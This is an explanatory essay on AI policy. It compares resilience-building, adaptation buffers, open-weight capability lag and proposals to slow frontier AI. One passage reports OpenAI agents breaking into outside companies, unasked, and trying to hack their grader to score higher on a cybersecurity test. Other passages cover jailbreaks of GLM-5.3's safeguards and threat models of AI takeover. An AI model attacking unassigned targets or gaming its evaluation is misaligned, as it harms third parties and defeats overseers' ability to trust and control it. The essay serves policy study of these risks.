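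Slow diffusion can also make defence harder. If organisations take decades to adopt new tools, hospitals and small government agencies will be slow to adopt defensive ones. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that hospitals and small agencies are poorly defended, and they don't expect a smooth transition by default. The cyberattacks of 2026 are therefore a more direct test of their argument about misuse than the job figures are.

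### Thompson's objection and the three marks of an extraordinary measure

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the original essay and agrees that the economy has looked normal so far, but he is much more worried about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say he argues that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that past experience doesn't reveal, and that AI is especially abnormal because even its developers don't know some of its dangers. He concludes that governments need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

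Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Thompson never says exactly what these regulations would be, so they offer their own definition. A measure is more extraordinary the more of these three marks it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but that nobody has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

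An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three marks, while a law that paid researchers to report software flaws would have none. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out extraordinary measures, but they want a stronger justification for each additional mark. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and US controls on chip exports modest.

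Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly that restrictions meant to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading would have to keep growing. Nuclear non-proliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to other models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. If non-proliferation delays the spread by only a few months, they would use that time to build resilience.

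### Encryption and bug-finding tools

The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed giving itself a secret way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

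The encryption case shows that restrictions can block a technology's most valuable uses before anyone knows what those will be. It is a weaker guide to AI that can carry out attacks, because encryption mainly protects its users.

Automated bug-finding tools are a closer comparison. Some feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, while others work out which inputs would make it fail. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if society could adapt to these tools without extraordinary measures, it may be able to adapt to language models that find bugs too.

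Earlier changes in computer security were painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and earlier government action might have reduced the damage. Older bug-finding tools gave experts a list of flaws, but AI agents can increasingly turn a flaw into a working attack for someone with little expertise. This history is therefore better evidence that defenders should have strong tools than that everyone can safely have them immediately.

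### Can resilience deal with unknown dangers?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Thompson that AI will bring surprises. In their guide, they write that most observers were surprised by chatbot companions and by the harm some users suffered from overly agreeable chatbots, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted hadn't materialised. They think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, and they see this as a reason to build resilience.

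This is a good answer to proposals for banning particular uses, since nobody can write a rule against a danger nobody has thought of. It is a weaker answer to Thompson, because a regulator can hold back an entire model without knowing what is wrong with it, giving testers time to look for unknown dangers and defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could help in this way, but disagree with Thompson mainly about how far governments should go and whether they would stop there.

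### Why governments neglect resilience

Governments have done little to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to get warnings and help to thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this kind of work hard.

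Restricting AI companies is easier than strengthening ordinary institutions. A president can impose restrictions alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

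This explanation is plausible, but it reveals a weakness in their proposal. A strategy that depends on competent, well-coordinated government may fail in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Narayanan and Kapoor know reform will be hard, but argue it is worth the effort because governments will need the same skills to deal with later technologies.

### How the 2025 claims have held up

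Software engineering has been an early test, because AI is especially good at writing code and few regulations restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%.

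The two figures can differ so much because coding is only part of the work. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of it. If that third became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a team could complete about 40% more projects. Even instant coding would allow only 50% more. Larger gains would require AI to take over the deciding and delivering as well. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models alone to bring this about, partly because society can choose to keep people accountable.

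Their prediction of slow economic change has held up fairly well so far. Employment of American software engineers was still growing, although probably more slowly than it would have without AI. Their account of adoption has changed more. In 2025 they said AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but by June 2026 they called adoption in the field "exceptionally rapid". In July, Narayanan still maintained that the deeper reorganisation of work had not really begun, even in software. But Clark says teams at Anthropic changed their work and hiring within months, which suggests that it has begun in at least one company.

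Reliability remains a problem, as they predicted. Narayanan's team tested whether models released over about two years give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and avoid serious damage. Accuracy rose dramatically over that time, but Narayanan reported that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task needs constant supervision, whereas one that completes the same 70% of tasks every time is useful for those tasks.

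Their doubts about the speed of AI research have held up less well. In 2025 they suggested that crowding around popular ideas might slow it down, but the best models have improved enormously since then. METR, which evaluates AI models, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The estimate relies on Anthropic's internal data, and other analysts see no general acceleration yet. In July 2026 Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Two months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though he had expected AI to do best where people can check the answer, as in mathematics.

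AI still did badly at less clearly defined research in a test that Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

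Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious in their claims about self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and that their framework would hold even if it happened. In July 2026 Narayanan thought at least some form of it was achievable in the laboratory, and defended the framework "unless and until" something like it makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still denied that it would suddenly put everyone out of work.

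In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation of its own research, Narayanan went further. He expects people to keep control while AI does individual tasks, as long as they oversee enough of the process. Fully automated self-improvement could break that control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. In 2025, he and Kapoor had wanted regulators to concentrate mainly on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. To enforce a limit on self-improvement, regulators would have to know what AI companies are doing in their laboratories long before the public can use the results.

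## The case for using the time before a capability spreads

Early knowledge of what AI companies are building would also help the people who have to defend against it. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a model that one company controls, and some months pass before anyone can download an equally capable one. Some researchers doubt that governments could permanently stop such abilities from spreading, and they want society to use those months to build specific defences. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they would put most of these defences outside the AI model, but they want them ready before the ability spreads. Their case depends on how long a capability takes to spread and how long a defence takes to build.

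### Five steps from a model to a disaster

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates prevention from adaptation. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Preparation accounted for 27% of climate spending in a 2023 OECD estimate.

Bernardi and colleagues support both kinds of measure for AI, but they expect prevention to become less effective as more people learn to build advanced models. In 2020 OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million worth of computing to train GPT-3, an early language model. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and people who have a model's weights can often remove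 its safeguards cheaply. Meta once offered a model to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week.

Bernardi and colleagues look for other places where society can step in by dividing the route to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In one example, spear phishing, a criminal tailors a message to one person to trick them into giving away access to a computer system. A company develops a model that can write such messages (development), and criminals get hold of it (diffusion). One of them uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for the message, and the criminal reaches secret files (initial harm). He sells them to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result (impact).

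Developers and regulators can act on development and diffusion, for instance by releasing a model to a few users at a time. Adaptation covers the rest:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details out of public view, and the state can make punishment more likely.
- Defence keeps an attempt from succeeding. The manufacturer can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let very few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
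- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The manufacturer can store misleading documents among the real ones. Because weapon designs are hard to use without the know-how of the engineers behind them, the government can also give those engineers reasons not to work for the buyer.

None of these measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed, and remedies halve the damage from each success. Total harm falls to an eighth of its original level. But if AI also lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, total harm rises by a quarter instead.

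Bernardi and colleagues apply the same division to other threats:

| | Attack on a power grid | Fake videos in an election | AI that takes over important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Laws against interference | Limits on automation in high-stakes roles |
| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws | Labels that show where a video came from | Human approval for each major decision |
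| Remedy | Backup power and practised repairs | A new election, in extreme cases | Removal of harmful AI systems from their roles |

They offer these as ideas and don't claim that each would work. The remedy for AI decision-makers is the least convincing, since it would work only if people still had the power to remove them.

Societies must keep revising such measures because AI models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and forecasts the risks, compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. The results feed into the next round. Useful information can arrive early, when a company reports a large training run or tests a finished model for dangerous abilities, or late, when usage records and accident reports reveal what the tests missed. Two American research agencies acted early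 by paying to strengthen critical infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

Carrying out a response can take much longer than choosing one. Countries took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and the link between tobacco and disease is simpler than most links between an AI model and a social harm. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep the cycle going, a narrower definition than Bengio and colleagues use.

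### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote that the time for this kind of work is limited. She used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before criminals and terrorists gain an AI capability that people already know is coming soon.

Toner starts from the observation that each new leading model costs more to train than its predecessors, while the cost of matching a level of ability falls quickly once some model has reached it. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A government can therefore find out who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few companies with enormous data centres, but to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more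 people every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect such restrictions to keep growing. Toner compares them to nuclear inspections in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

For attackers, the cost can fall even more abruptly. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, attackers don't have to train anything and pay only to run the model, so a single release can end the buffer for everyone. Running costs have also dropped. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell fiftyfold in three years.

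Toner wants governments to use the buffer for urgent preparation. For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the threats they will soon face and helping them rework their security. Companies would use the best models to build new defences into common software before attackers had the same abilities, and governments would plan how the economy could recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for DNA and other key materials, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, storing protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these lists only as a sketch.

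Many of these measures don't involve AI. Even an AI model better than the attackers' doesn't protect a water company until somebody has connected it to the company's systems, checked its suggestions and made the repairs. Some people argue that defenders will always be safe as long as they have the better model, which Toner thinks can work to some extent in some cases.

### A worked example with invented numbers

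Suppose forecasters predict a dangerous capability three months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model six months later. The buffer is 3 + 6 = 9 months. If hospitals need 18 months to install the right defences and start on the day of the warning, they are exposed for 18 − 9 = 9 months.

Society can close that gap in several ways (all figures are in months):

| Change | Warning before the capability appears | Time until it spreads | Time to build defences | Exposure |
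|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Earlier warning | 12 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Later spread | 3 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Faster defence | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Some of each | 6 | 9 | 15 | 0 |

A month gained in any column reduces exposure by a month, but the drawbacks differ. An earlier warning is easy to issue but more likely to be wrong, so a government that acts on it may pay for defences against a threat that never arrives. Delaying the spread also keeps the model from people who would have used it well. Building defences faster takes money and staff, but it also protects hospitals better against ordinary criminals.

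Toner favours both ways of lengthening the buffer. She supports trials in which companies measure how much their models help people with steps towards a biological weapon, because society can learn from the results what is coming. She also supports limited delays, such as the existing habit of keeping frontier models private for months before anyone releases an open equivalent. She opposes trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

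The example assumes officials act on the warning at once. Exposure rises from 9 months to 12 if they wait until the first model with the capability is on sale, and to the full 18 if they wait until criminals can download an equivalent.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best available measure of how long a capability takes to spread is the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Recent estimates of this lag differ by a factor of about two. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December.

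Much of the difference comes from what Raschka and Epoch AI measured. Raschka used an index of general ability, on which the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't come out until November, so it had no effect on Epoch AI's estimate. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

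The lag also varies with the difficulty of the attack. The British government's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the best open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and about seven on the network, though the institute considers the network result weaker evidence. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so defenders seem to have less time than before.

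The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model replaced it. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It also counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better, which gives a shorter lag than Raschka's rule that the scores must match.

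Developers' models may also score better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A planner who looks only at public scores might therefore underestimate the buffer.

All these estimates count from when a closed model appears. Raschka includes only models that the public can use and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Any such private period lengthens the buffer only if the company tells somebody who can prepare.

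A capability also does not reach everyone at once. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A well-funded criminal group may therefore have a capability long before a lone attacker can run it at home, although the attacker may be able to pay for access to someone else's computers.

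For a hospital worried about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity estimates are more relevant than Raschka's general one, and four to seven months is a reasonable planning range. That is close to the six months in the invented example. Toner says many supporters of non-proliferation privately hope to delay open releases by much longer, a year or two.

### A buffer from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave defenders a head start by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, GLM-5.3 was available to anyone. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if a rival's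 model looks dangerous, but GLM-5.3 also scores only a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

The selected defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it may now be the most dangerous part of the process, so software makers have to shorten it.

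There was also little warning. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so a government that had timed its preparations to that trend would have lost more time than Anthropic's restricted release then provided.

### When the buffer is too short

Toner doesn't claim her approach will definitely work. Critical infrastructure may prove extremely hard to overhaul, or somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no lag, because attackers would already have the models.

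She is most worried about very fast progress, when several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states. To use invented numbers again, if each defence takes 18 months and a new dangerous capability appears every six months, a country has to run three large programmes at once, probably with many of the same engineers and officials. The work could fall behind even if each buffer were long enough by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century would make this much worse, because the time between threats would shrink while hospitals would still need just as long to replace their computers.

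One buffer that Toner described may already have run out. In 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of doing so. If open-weight models are less than a year behind in biology, as they seem to be on most other tests, anyone may now be able to download a model that gives this help. Screening DNA orders and monitoring disease would still be useful, but the deadline for having them in place would have passed.

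Toner says her argument about buffers doesn't cover AI takeover. Societies have long dealt with criminals using new tools, and they usually adapt, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people. A system that tried to take control might do so inside the company that built it, before any capability had spread, leaving no buffer. Someone who thinks takeover is the main danger can accept everything Toner says about hackers and still want to restrict the most advanced AI.

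### Attempts to measure readiness

To learn whether a country could be ready in time, somebody has to measure its defences as well as the lag. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring defences with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more security specialists or screening DNA orders. An AI company could use the results to set stricter safeguards where defences are weak, and a government could use them to decide where to spend.

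Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and government cybersecurity. They couldn't tell whether Australia was ready, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources only rank countries against one another, and even the top-ranked country can be badly prepared. Good data on cybersecurity were scarce, and some of the proposed indicators are rough proxies. For example, the number of people who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, stands in for the number of security professionals. They left out loss of control over AI because researchers hadn't yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

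In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the method to companies that supply AI agents. They drew up 16 indicators, such as whether a company can stop an agent quickly, keeps records of what the agent did and reports accidents publicly. They then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator.

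Microsoft did best on measures that also help it sell products, such as giving every agent a traceable identity, testing agents before release and offering security software. The documents contained much less on commitments that could cost it money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people its agents harm and limits it would never cross. Even models in its highest risk category get further review rather than a ban on deployment. Microsoft also promotes increasingly independent "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues count as adding to society's vulnerability.

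This pattern fits what one would expect from commercial incentives, but it comes from a single company. Public documents also can't show whether Microsoft carries out the measures it describes or has others it hasn't published. Simons and colleagues haven't yet tested whether companies with better coverage have fewer accidents.

Both methods have a more basic gap for planning around a buffer, because they mostly record whether a defence exists and not how many months it takes to put in place. Gandhi and colleagues suggest one indicator that comes close to measuring this time, the rate at which organisations install security updates. Governments could also time other tasks, such as getting a warning to every hospital or delivering protective equipment to every region, and compare the results with the four to seven months that open-weight models now take to catch up in cybersecurity.

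## The case for slowing or restricting the most advanced AI

Open-weight models catch up with the most advanced models in four to seven months, and few hospitals could rebuild their computer systems in that time. A society can build its defences faster or try to gain time by slowing or restricting the most advanced AI. People who favour slowing or restricting it doubt that building defences faster will be enough, especially now that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Some also fear an AI takeover, which might leave no time to prepare.

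Slowing AI development delays when a capability first exists anywhere, while restricting access limits who can use it once it exists. A company that trains models at full speed but sells none of them restricts access without slowing development. This keeps the models from criminals, but it doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves in the laboratory, and it leaves the company with tools nobody else has.

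### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In the most prominent case for slowing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies, including his own, must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now supports slowing because of two developments since then.

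One argument for slowing down was that progress had sped up from about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Someone who had counted on two years to prepare would have about 18 months at the bottom of that range and eight at the top.

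The other was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of its agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack these companies. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents will attack targets nobody gave them, but not of how soon they could do it on that scale.

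OpenAI paused its training after the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

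Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators such as METR nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, Anthropic committed only to the first step, and evaluators can check what the company does but don't slow it down.

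### What Anthropic held back in November

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several measures:

- Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
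- For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use that model to develop more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt.

The training delay and the 14-day wait slow development, while the release pause restricts access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

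Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. But its October prospectus for investors had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

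Amodei still opposes a complete stop. He says it might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, because the promise to stop means little unless the company can recognise when to keep it.

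### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The delay shrinks because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms and running smaller experiments, using existing models to help. When pre-training starts in January, the new model will benefit from what they have learned since November, so it will arrive later but should be better than the November version would have been. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made their work 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would lose them about two and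 a half days of research (42 × 0.06). The forecasters' model is far more detailed, but it also assumes that research continues.

Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will recover some of the delay, but far from all of it. He calls six weeks very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can greatly affect a company's place in the race while hardly changing the date when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out how well protected the model will be on that date. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, they will be more secure even if the date barely moves.

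The 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept applying it to each new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

| Wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
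|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | no separate estimate | no separate estimate | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | no estimate |

The total is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, the gain falls well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

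### What a coordinated slowdown would change

If Anthropic slows down alone, its competitors can take the lead and AI keeps advancing. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by continuing while the others wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing at every frontier company, rather than occasional decisions by one of them. A shared rule would let companies wait without losing their places. But if they all delayed a training run by six weeks and continued their research, they could still make up most of the lost time, so a rule meant to gain a year would also have to slow the research.

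The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several ways to slow AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. A less drastic rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be paying for improvements that its competitors could copy.

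Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. The public would then probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them for this work, which would give society more time to react. The rule would have a much larger effect if AI improves itself quickly than if it doesn't, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion have less reason to oppose it.

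The forecasters would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In an example with assumed figures, the chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under this system, or roughly 1% per company per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The forecasters call their own limit enormously high, but think even that might be very hard to meet. If one accepts the assumed risks, that strengthens their case for a longer slowdown. But the system depends on reliable estimates of those risks, and nobody has yet shown that people can make them.

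### Would China simply carry on?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this help.

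ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing models but waited longer to release them, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and the true gap might even widen. This is a good argument against the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead, but it offers less support for a slowdown lasting many years.

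Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, because he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and the American lead is much shorter than the time he thinks they need. The pause would be partly meant to convince China that the United States is serious, and he would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A delay that long would almost certainly need China's agreement, and the two countries would have to be able to check on each other.

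### Enforcement and antitrust law

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI's harms worse, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares METR's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The first months of the evaluator scheme partly support him. Mowshowitz says companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. By November, Amodei himself was saying that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

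An agreement among the companies could also be illegal, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement even if the motive is safety. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant an exemption. The White House has since hosted the leaders of the main technology companies, who signed an accord. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz calls it "morally binding" and says it gave the leaders the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards.

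That probably makes a federal case against such meetings less likely, but the accord doesn't change antitrust law, which private parties can also sue under. A common safety test would be easier to defend than a joint limit on research. If Congress imposed the same limit on every company, the companies wouldn't need to agree on one themselves. Legislation would therefore address both enforcement and antitrust, though passing it would take longer than convening the chief executives.

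### Restricting access instead

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed restricting access in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, a policy they called non-proliferation. It has three parts:

- Compute security means controlling advanced AI chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons. Officials would license exports and keep track of where the chips go.
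- Information security means protecting model weights and important research from spies, thieves and disloyal employees.
- Safeguards make a model harder to misuse. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and check the identity of customers who need sensitive information for legitimate work.

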